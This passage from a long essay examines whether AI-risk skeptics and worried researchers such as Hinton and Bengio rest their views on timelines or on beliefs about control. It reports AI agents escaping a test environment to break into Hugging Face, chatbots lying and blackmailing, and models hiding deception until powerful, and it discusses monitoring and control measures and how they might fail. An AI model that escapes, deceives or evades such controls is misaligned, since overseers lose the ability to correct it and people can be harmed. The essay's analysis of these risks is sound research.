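We also can't tell from the vote which argument persuaded people. LeCun accepted that machines will surpass us, while Mitchell rejected the whole scenario, and someone could have voted with them for either reason. Von Wendt, who says he is heavily biased towards the other side, noticed this difference and summarised all four speakers' positions. In his summary, Mitchell's reason for not fearing a machine with foolish goals is conceptual, because she thinks a superintelligence would understand what we really want. But her reason for not fearing a rogue AI or a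 gradual loss of human control is about timing, because she thinks AI will remain below the human level for a long time.

Mitchell also relied on timing in an interview before the debate. She told the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, that "right now" AI systems have no agency or desires, and that she couldn't say what AI would be like in 500 years. She thought the only plausible route to extinction was people using AI to cause harm, and she doubted that such harm would lead to extinction, because society's many layers of institutions and technologies offer some protection against sudden shocks.

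She also corrected the popular story that GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a Captcha, which Marcus had cited as a warning. According to Mitchell, GPT-4 couldn't hire anybody or even use the web, and a human typed everything in and suggested using a worker from the website TaskRabbit. The correction shows how much of an AI's apparent independence can come from the people running it, but it was about a 2023 model, not today's agents.

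### What Mitchell thought by 2026

Mitchell rates AI's abilities more highly than she once did. In 2019 she wrote that the best machines were far below humans in all but fairly narrow areas. In her June 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, she credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She accepts that it can replace human intelligence in some fields.

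Her view of what AI is has hardly changed. She writes that an LLM has no body, no conception of itself and "no self-generated desires or motivations". She acknowledges that the success of LLMs has encouraged people to believe that intelligence can be separated from bodies, emotions and caring, but argues that their failures suggest it can't. AI is "jagged", meaning it can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple found that models did much worse on such problems when the problem included an irrelevant remark, in this case that five of the kiwis were rather small.

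Models have improved since that test and may no longer have this particular weakness. Mitchell's claim that general intelligence is inseparable from bodies and drives would be hard to defend if LLMs lost their jaggedness altogether while still having neither. The claim would look stronger if the jaggedness persisted in much more capable models.

The essay's subtitle, about "dangerous unknowns", isn't good evidence that Mitchell had become more worried. She explained in her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose the title, and that she had proposed "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". She does take chatbots' bad behavior seriously, and according to her newsletter, she wrote a column for *Science* in July 2025 about why they were lying and blackmailing. But in the Yale essay she still presents the idea of an agent that goes "rogue", with a humanlike urge for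 power, as one metaphor among several. An alternative she describes is to treat AI as a social technology, like writing or the library. The essay appeared a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Jordan on science fiction and bad engineering

Jordan discussed that incident in an interview that *Libération* published on 4 October 2026. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) suggested to him that he had been calling the concept of superintelligence absurd for years. "Not absurd," Jordan replied, "but let's say it's a science-fiction term." He doesn't mind people talking about far-fetched ideas, but he thinks they do real harm when they dominate public discussion.

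He then summarised Geoffrey Hinton's argument for superintelligence, roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have worked out how the brain works.
2. Engineers can reproduce it in silicon.
3. They can then copy it as many times as they like.
4. Combining what all the copies learn produces something like exponential growth, and so superintelligence.

Jordan said none of these steps is credible. He has a good case against the first, since nobody has a complete account of how the brain works. But a machine may not need to work like a brain to be very capable, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. His dismissal is least convincing on the third step, because AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of the same model. They can also train a new model on what the copies of an old one did, which is a slow version of the fourth step. That doesn't mean the growth will be exponential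 or lead to superintelligence, which is the part of Hinton's argument, as Jordan tells it, that most needs support.

Jordan said of the Hugging Face incident that "above all, these are bad engineering practices". He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. In his view, OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments", and people were now telling a story about self-aware agents looking for a way to destroy humanity. Podrocket's notes to a May 2026 podcast with him, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, list a chapter called "Safety is a property of the whole system", which fits this attitude.

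Like Ng, Jordan suspects the motives of people who issue warnings, though this has no bearing on whether the warnings are correct. He called the young employees who resign in protest naive and the companies' calls for regulation "theater", but made an exception for Bengio, who he said works directly on safety.

### Is "never" a timeline?

If advanced AI will never arrive, the overall risk from it is zero, however dangerous it would be. A critic could say that Mitchell and Jordan are extreme versions of Skeptic X, because "never" is the latest possible date.

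Mitchell and Jordan have both said things that support the idea that skeptics rate AI risk low because advanced AI is far off. Mitchell's 2019 essay puts general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, which features Jordan among academics who challenge Silicon Valley's predictions, reports that they think AGI is still far off and that generative AI won't lead to it. But Mitchell's estimate is a parenthetical aside, and her argument about goals doesn't depend on it.

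Conditional risk can be calculated for someone who thinks superintelligence will come late, but not for someone who thinks it will never come. Skeptic X's conditional risk is the overall 1% divided by the 5% chance of arrival, or 20%. For someone who gives superintelligence no chance, the calculation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

People can say that something will never happen because they think it won't be achieved or because they think the idea itself doesn't make sense. Someone who believes that people will never reach another star can still describe what the journey would be like, but nobody can say what would follow from finding the largest whole number, because there is no such number. A person who thinks that "superintelligence" describes nothing definite has a similar problem when an interviewer says, "Suppose it arrives in 2030." They can't easily answer because they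 don't know what is supposed to have arrived.

Jordan would probably reject the question for that reason. Mitchell could answer part of it. She ended her 2019 essay with the hope that "our future thinking computers" would one day understand intelligence, so she does not rule out human-level machines. Her argument implies that such a machine would have common sense and some humanlike values, whether it arrived in 2030 or 2130. This claim about conditional risk puts her closer to Skeptic Y than to Skeptic X. But if the machine arrived in 2030, she would have been wrong by decades about how hard general intelligence is to build, which would be a reason to trust her theory of it less.

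An interviewer could learn more by avoiding the word "superintelligence" and asking how likely software would be to cause a catastrophe if, by 2030, it could do all of an AI company's research, break into most computer networks and work for weeks unsupervised. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a muddled concept can still answer that question. Von Wendt recalls that, in the debate, Mitchell declined to put a number on the risk.

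### Dangerous without being superintelligent

Software like that could do great harm whether or not anyone can define superintelligence. The mayor's AI could deceive a town with only a persuasive voice and control of the telephone system. Mitchell's argument rules out a machine that is better than people at everything and still foolish, but not one that is far better than people at programming and foolish about much else, which is close to her own description of jagged AI.

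Mitchell answered in the Munk Debate that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacked such basic parts of intelligence as insight into its own goals and the likely effects of its actions. That is true, but people may do it anyway. Jordan has complained that OpenAI was "letting the agents do whatever they wanted". If he is right, a leading company has already done something close to what Mitchell dismissed as senseless.

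Jordan answers that such incidents are engineering failures, and he expects "other episodes". His answer suggests that better engineering would prevent these failures, but not that they will stay small. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal was a failure of engineering and management, and it killed thousands of people.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport shares their disbelief but is more alarmed. He thinks superintelligence can never exist, but that pursuing it is still dangerous because it leads AI companies to run reckless experiments. He thinks the companies could avoid much of the danger by following ordinary safety procedures and concentrating on useful products. Since he doesn't expect them to reform themselves, he wants outside intervention.

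## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, also think that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They go further than Mitchell and Jordan by giving a detailed account of the coming decades that doesn't involve superintelligence. They expect AI to transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but slowly and under human control. Their low concern about extinction could therefore depend on their long timeline or on their separate expectation that humans will stay in control.

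### The position in 2023

Narayanan's earlier view appears in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), a reply to the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Bengio signed. The three writers accepted that recent advances had perhaps made a future AI more likely to go rogue and wipe out humanity. But they believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, society should give more weight to urgent harms, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom.

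This argument depends on runaway AI being far off, but it lowers the priority of the risk, not its probability. Unlike Ng, the three did not call preparation premature. They wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and be ready for new ones. They also thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. If they were right, a late arrival of runaway AI would be less reassuring.

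### From the laboratory to the workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications, and adoption. A method such as the LLM gives computers new abilities. An application turns those abilities into a product, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use it. The stages move at different speeds, and they think adoption is especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences.

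They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because simple models are easier to check. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was meant to predict.

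Habits and organisations also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had rearranged whole factories around production lines.

The outside world also limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to collect experience on real roads, where safety limited how quickly they could expand testing.

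Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would apply even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. It therefore separates the date when a laboratory has a capable system from the date when such systems do much of the world's important work, two dates that many timelines merge. Someone could expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2060. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Their reaction makes sense for a thesis about adoption, since the quality of one model is weak evidence about how fast society will change.

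Slow adoption lowers the risk only if the harm comes from AI that society has adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small counterexample, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and the harm didn't depend on hospitals, banks or other institutions adopting them first.

### Capability and power

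The rest of the argument is about control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they describe the fear of losing control as the fear that growing capability will give AI more power and that enough power will lead to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop more capable AI from gaining power, so they try to align it before it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining a dangerous amount of power.

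They think this is feasible because people become more capable by using tools. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, though their brains are much the same as those of their distant ancestors. AI is another such tool, so they compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and they doubt that AI alone would be meaningfully more capable in most real tasks. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

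Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering and don't require engineers to give a machine good values. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Monitoring alerts people when the system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and simpler, more reliable AI can oversee more capable AI.

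Organisations would also test an AI in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Such tests would catch a machine that misunderstands people, but they might miss one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to risk an attack, like Russell's coffee robot. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

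Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further research could show the risk was zero all along. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its path either led to Earth or didn't, and more measurements settled which. Calling a risk speculative is not a low estimate, because the risk could also turn out to be certain. They decline to put a number on AI risk because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate one.

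### Resilience instead of restriction

This uncertainty shapes their policy advice, which favors resilience over restrictions on who can build or obtain powerful AI. Resilience is a society's capacity to prevent shocks from doing harm and to limit the damage when they do. For example, an AI asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud no matter who or what wrote the message. They argue that restrictions would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on a few companies whose safeguards might fail.

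Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their advice is a bet. Releasing models openly would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

The parts of their case depend on speed to different degrees:

| Part of the case | What it depends on | If powerful AI spread within a few years |
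|---|---|---|
| Institutions have decades to adapt | Slow adoption | Fails |
| Organisations test AI in minor roles first | Control, and time for the tests | Weaker |
| Regulators stop companies from competing by cutting safety | Control, and time to write and enforce rules | Weaker |
| Limited access, monitoring and fail-safes keep AI from gaining power | Control | Holds if organisations still use them |
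| People with AI can match AI acting alone | The view that biology rarely limits human performance | Doesn't depend on speed |
| Defenders keep up with attackers | Access to good tools, and time to repair weaknesses | Weaker |

### The joint statement

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), defined strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt, handle new situations, act autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans. They could do virtually everything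 people can, but faster and more cheaply.

Both sides agreed that AI would broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all", because such AI would be better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones became automated. Kapoor and Narayanan added that in such a world their view would have "failed and/or is no longer useful".

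This is the closest Narayanan and Kapoor have come to saying what they would think if advanced AI arrived soon. But describing AI as "not normal" doesn't imply that it would be fatal. The group's agreed reason concerns work, and none of its members gave a probability of extinction.

The definition of strong AGI matters too. Anyone who supposes that it has been deployed has assumed away the slow adoption on which much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends. If it is also as reliable and adaptable as the best humans, most of the usual obstacles are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think nobody can produce it in a laboratory just by scaling up LLMs, because it would need a long cycle of feedback from the real world. If it arrived by 2035, they would have been wrong about how AI develops as well as about the date.

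Narayanan and Kapoor also didn't claim that strong AGI would be safe if it came late. They wrote that their framework might remain useful along a gradual route to it, but that no one can reasonably foresee and plan for the endpoint. In their 2025 essay, they had compared predicting the world after advanced AI to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They don't fit Skeptic X or Skeptic Y because they don't estimate how risky strong AGI would be if it arrived, whatever the date.

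A made-up example shows why that gap matters. Suppose someone gives strong AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a decade and puts the risk of extinction without it at 0.1%. If the risk with strong AGI is 1%, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.15%. If the risk with strong AGI is 50%, the overall risk is about 2.6%. The result depends mainly on the risk if strong AGI arrives, and the normal technology argument includes no estimate of that.

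In the statement, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect. They wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, including nuclear weapons and data centres. But they disagreed about controls other than alignment, and agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive would not settle that dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan thought these controls would help manage AI's effects, while the *AI 2027* authors expected them to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

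The three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the *AI 2027* team had already rejected six of the argument's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of AI progress has strict limits, and that control without alignment is enough.

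Adoption could be fast if AI did the work of adoption itself. An AI as adaptable as a person could connect itself to a company's old software, learn the job from colleagues and prepare the paperwork for regulators. Companies could add it as they add new employees, without rebuilding their factories.

Narayanan (2026) replied to the idea of a "drop-in replacement" in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He recalled that factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which brought little benefit. He argued that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory, in regulation, unwritten knowledge, and medical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. Coding was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, so even if AI did it instantly, a project would still take two thirds as long.

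That calculation is sound for AI that only codes. Strong AGI could, by definition, do the rest of the engineer's work too, and comparing AI to a new power source makes less sense as AI becomes more like a capable employee. Laws and medical trials would still take time, but an AI company can change how it does its own research without waiting for either.

How much experience AI needs is also in dispute. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described two causes of delay in her piece with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for systems to run into failures in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects. A reader of the joint statement asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor really thought AI would need 10,000 examples, rather than 10, to learn to book complicated trips. In their 2025 essay, they had noted that LLMs can already learn some tasks from a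 few examples, but they doubted that a single breakthrough would extend this to every kind of task. If one did, an important reason to expect slow progress would disappear.

### Competition and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition could make companies abandon the strictest control measure, human approval of every AI decision. They expect it either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe alternative, so they prefer cheaper methods such as monitoring and audits.

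They also argue that poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, took the lead in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Where companies' carelessness mainly harms others, regulation can force the companies to bear the cost, as it did in mining, meatpacking and aviation.

But Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly. They concede that some uses of AI will be more like social media than like cars, and that regulation could come too late if adoption were very fast. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in important tasks, even where there was no regulation. Their answer to competition therefore depends partly on slow adoption. They also left military AI out of their analysis, although armies have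 strong reasons to move quickly.

### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that he agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate. Their view of jobs rests on slow adoption, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so their view of misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders.

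Unreliability slows the adoption of AI but gives much less protection against attacks. If an agent succeeds at each task 70% of the time, a business that needs ten independent tasks to go right will get all ten only about 3% of the time. A criminal may need only one success, and even an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time.

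Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect a smooth transition. They wrote that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. But they thought restrictions on AI could delay the danger by a few months at most, because freely available models were only months behind the best ones. So they wanted governments to focus on defences instead.

They also accepted more evidence that AI can work autonomously. The joint statement had predicted that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement, pointing out that the "single prompt" behind the project was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the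 code. But they also saw "mounting evidence" that agents could work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The joint statement's forecast that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 also looks doubtful after the year's mathematical results, if mathematics counts as science.

None of this shortened their forecast for how long AI would take to change society. In the July keynote, Narayanan said that restructuring work around AI would take decades and had not really started, even in software. He reported that leading agents had become dramatically more accurate over about two years, but that their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. However, he now said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as the example.

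He took that possibility seriously but did not expect it to lead automatically to superintelligence. He thought a company might automate improvements to speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, long before it automated creativity, which is much harder to test. He also rejected the hope that alignment would make it safe for AI to own and run companies. He argued that a future in which AI hires and fires people is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned.

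Meanwhile, people at AI companies were calling for ways to slow development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that society might need "the option to buy time". In a September note about a chart Anthropic had published on the automation of its work, Narayanan wrote that he didn't think the chart implied an intelligence explosion was close, and that people could stay in control as long as the research process kept enough points for human oversight. But he added that "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement without people in the loop, is where "this balance of agency can break". He thought regulating full RSI was more important and practical than limiting computing power.

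Narayanan and Kapoor came to think agents could do more, but they still expected social change to be slow, and neither gave a higher estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan did become more specific about where control could fail. In 2025 he and Kapoor had said the risks came mainly from deployment, and they approved of regulators who focused on how people use AI. By September 2026 he wanted rules for a process that could happen entirely inside an AI company, before anyone else had adopted the result.

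## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: concern that rose as timelines shortened

Most of the skeptics described so far have stayed calm about extinction as AI improved, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, did not. Both once expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. In the spring of 2023 they shortened their estimates to between 5 and 20 years, and at about the same time they began to warn the public about extinction. People who are calm only because advanced AI is far off should react this way when it seems closer. But Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds about other things in those months, and some of those changes would have worried them even if they had still thought advanced AI was far off.

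### Hinton's dates

In 2015 a reporter overheard Hinton talking to Nick Bostrom at a London conference. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When the reporter asked whether anyone could control an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things have "not a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He admitted that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

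Hinton therefore doubted that people could control advanced AI even when he thought it was at least 55 years away. Apart from the missing numbers, this is Skeptic X's position.

By May 2023 Hinton had left Google and shortened his timeline. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his remark that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that he changed his mind because a chatbot could explain why his jokes were funny and solve his brain teasers. He now thought AI might overtake people in 5 to 20 years.

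The new date alone could explain his alarm, because a danger he already believed in might now arrive within a few years.

Hinton has given several risk figures since then. Two reports on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) and *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), cover the earliest and the latest. The others come from If Anyone Builds It's quotation collection *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*; PPC Land's report of a CBS interview; Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), which summarises a public discussion; and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

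| Date and source | Timing | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Toronto Life and 凤凰网 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | About 10% for catastrophic consequences |
| 2024, If Anyone Builds It | – | A personal estimate of more than 50% |
| April 2025, PPC Land | Superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less | – |
| July 2025, Digital Watch | – | 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years |
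| September 2026, 凤凰网 and Semafor | Disaster possible in perhaps 10 years or less | 10% for extinction is "a not unreasonable estimate" |
| October 2026, 凤凰网 | – | 10% to 20% for extinction in the next few decades |

Hinton kept shortening his timelines after 2023, but he did not keep raising his risk estimates. One explanation, based on the formula, is that someone who expects superintelligence within 20 years already thinks it will almost certainly arrive in "the next few decades", so shortening the forecast to 10 years can't add much to their risk estimate for that period.

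Another explanation is that Hinton doesn't calculate these figures. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to know that something extremely serious could happen. He said nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of overturning. A few weeks earlier he had told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, though 1% would be foolish. The gap between his usual 10% to 20% and his personal figure of more than 50% is also larger than any difference among the usual figures. A move from 20% to 10% therefore doesn't show that he became less worried.

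### Better learners than brains

Hinton also changed his mind in 2023 about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reported that he left Google partly for this reason and partly because of his age. Hinton said in an interview that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, far fewer than a brain, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He therefore suggested, according to Fortune (2023), that it might have a "much better learning algorithm". He told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying", because he had only recently concluded that digital intelligences might already be as good as people.

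The argument about connections is weak. GPT-4 learned from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so it may know more because it saw more, not because it learns better. Hinton's point about sharing knowledge is stronger. Copies of a network can each train on different material and then exchange their connection strengths, which brains can't do. Bengio adopted this argument and put human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, it would take about 13,000 years to read out a trillion 16-bit connection strengths.

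This belief raises both factors in the formula. If digital networks learn better than brains, AI will probably reach human level sooner and go well past it, which makes it harder to control. A person who came to believe this in 2023 would have shortened their timeline and raised their conditional estimate for the same reason.

Hinton's remarks about control have changed much less than his timelines. *'Sock puppets'*, by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), reports on a lecture he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. He said almost the same thing in 2015, when he expected advanced AI no sooner than 2070. This consistency is the best evidence that his concern grew mainly because his timeline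 shortened.

Hinton remembers this differently. He told the Toronto audience that throughout their careers he and his colleagues had assumed that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing, which is hard to reconcile with "hopeless". The 2015 remark deserves more weight because a reporter recorded it at the time, although he made it in a short conversation as a conference was ending. He may also have held both views, with a general doubt about control that didn't affect his work while the problem seemed to be one for a later generation.

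### Bengio's dates

Bengio explained his change of mind in more detail in an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalled reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument about losing control of AI but continued to feel good about his work.

He gave several reasons. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger appeared, and he thought human-level AI would probably be so unlike existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it. All of these reasons depend on human-level AI being far off. Yet when he argued with LeCun and Russell that year, he thought it reasonable, but not certain, that people could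 handle machines with the wrong values. Like Hinton in 2015, he thought advanced AI was far off but had some doubt that people could control it.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply what was missing. In 2023 he shortened his estimate for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, he gave the same range for superhuman AI with 95% confidence, and said his earlier range had been 20 to 100 years.

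In April 2023, Bengio wrote that he had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development because of an "unexpected acceleration." "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ..." he wrote, in a passage that Matuschak quotes in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*. He wrote this soon after the letter appeared, so hindsight is unlikely to have shaped it much.

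Bengio's view of the danger itself changed too. He realised that a bad actor could make a harmless-looking LLM malicious at almost no cost, with a little further training or just the right prompts. AutoGPT, a program that made a chatbot pursue goals on the internet, showed how easily a system that only answered questions could be made to act. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

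The first two are new beliefs about what AI would be like, and they raise the conditional risk. The conclusion about control is harder to classify, because nobody knew how to control an AI agent in 2019 either. Suppose Bengio had always thought a solution would take 30 years. It would arrive in time if human-level AI were 50 years away, but not if it were 15 years away. Shortening his timeline from 50 years to 15 would then sharply raise his conditional estimate, even though he had learned nothing new about how hard the problem is.

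### Four probabilities

In the *FAQ*, Bengio invited readers to estimate the risk by answering four questions. The first, A, asks for the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. B is the chance that somebody would then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal, and C the chance that somebody would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences would protect us. The risk is approximately:

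A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Only A is directly about timing. The numbers below are invented. The second-to-last column changes only the date, and the last column also lowers confidence in control.

| | Late date | Early date only | Early date and less faith in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: superhuman AI within ten years | 1% | 30% | 30% |
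| B: deliberate misuse | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C: dangerous misalignment | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| D: defences work | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Risk | 0.07% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

The earlier date multiplies the risk by 30, and the loss of faith in control multiplies it by almost 4, so timing accounts for about 72% of the rise on a log scale. Someone who heard only the first and last risk estimates could not work this out, because the total would have risen by about the same amount if the chance of arrival had risen fourfold and the rest of the formula thirtyfold.

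Outsiders can't fully separate the effect of shorter timelines on Hinton's and Bengio's concern from the effect of their views on control. *If Anyone Builds It* records that Bengio gave about a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome in 2023, but he didn't publish a figure for 2019 or his own answers to the four questions. His timelines before and after his concern grew are clear, but he has described his views on control only in words. Hinton's statements about control hardly changed, so timing probably explains most of the rise in his concern. Bengio's worries about timing and control both rose, and nobody can say by how much each did.

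The factors also affect each other. Bengio wrote in the *FAQ* that a slower arrival would give people more time to prepare, so a later date in A should also lower D. An exact split would have to count that effect as timing or as control, and either choice would be defensible.

### Looking away

Bengio suspects that wishful thinking helped keep him calm. He wrote that before 2023 he had been "somehow looking the other way". People want to see their work as good, he argued, so they brush aside the thought that it might be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that psychologists call this "motivated cognition", and that it had described his own research until the question "kind of exploded in my face". He also wrote that he could not stop thinking about the future of his 20-month-old grandchild.

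If he is right, the belief that advanced AI was far off was as much a convenient excuse as a reason for his lack of concern. It let him avoid an unpleasant question until ChatGPT removed the excuse. An outside observer couldn't tell which it was, since his concern would rise when the date moved in either case. The difference matters for other researchers, because someone who wants to avoid the question can replace one lost reassuring argument with another.

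This explanation can't establish who is right about the risk. Fear for a grandchild could lead someone to overestimate it, and pride in a career could lead someone to underestimate it. Bengio acknowledged that biases probably still affected his thinking.

### Hofstadter and Christiano

Douglas Hofstadter, whose 1979 doubts about thinking computers Mitchell cited, went through a similar change. In a podcast interview in June 2023, he said he had expected computers to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He had accepted in principle that they could match it, but the goal seemed so remote that he wasn't worried. Computer victories at chess and Go, better machine translation and then LLMs undermined that belief. He was now torn between 5 years, 20 years and having no idea.

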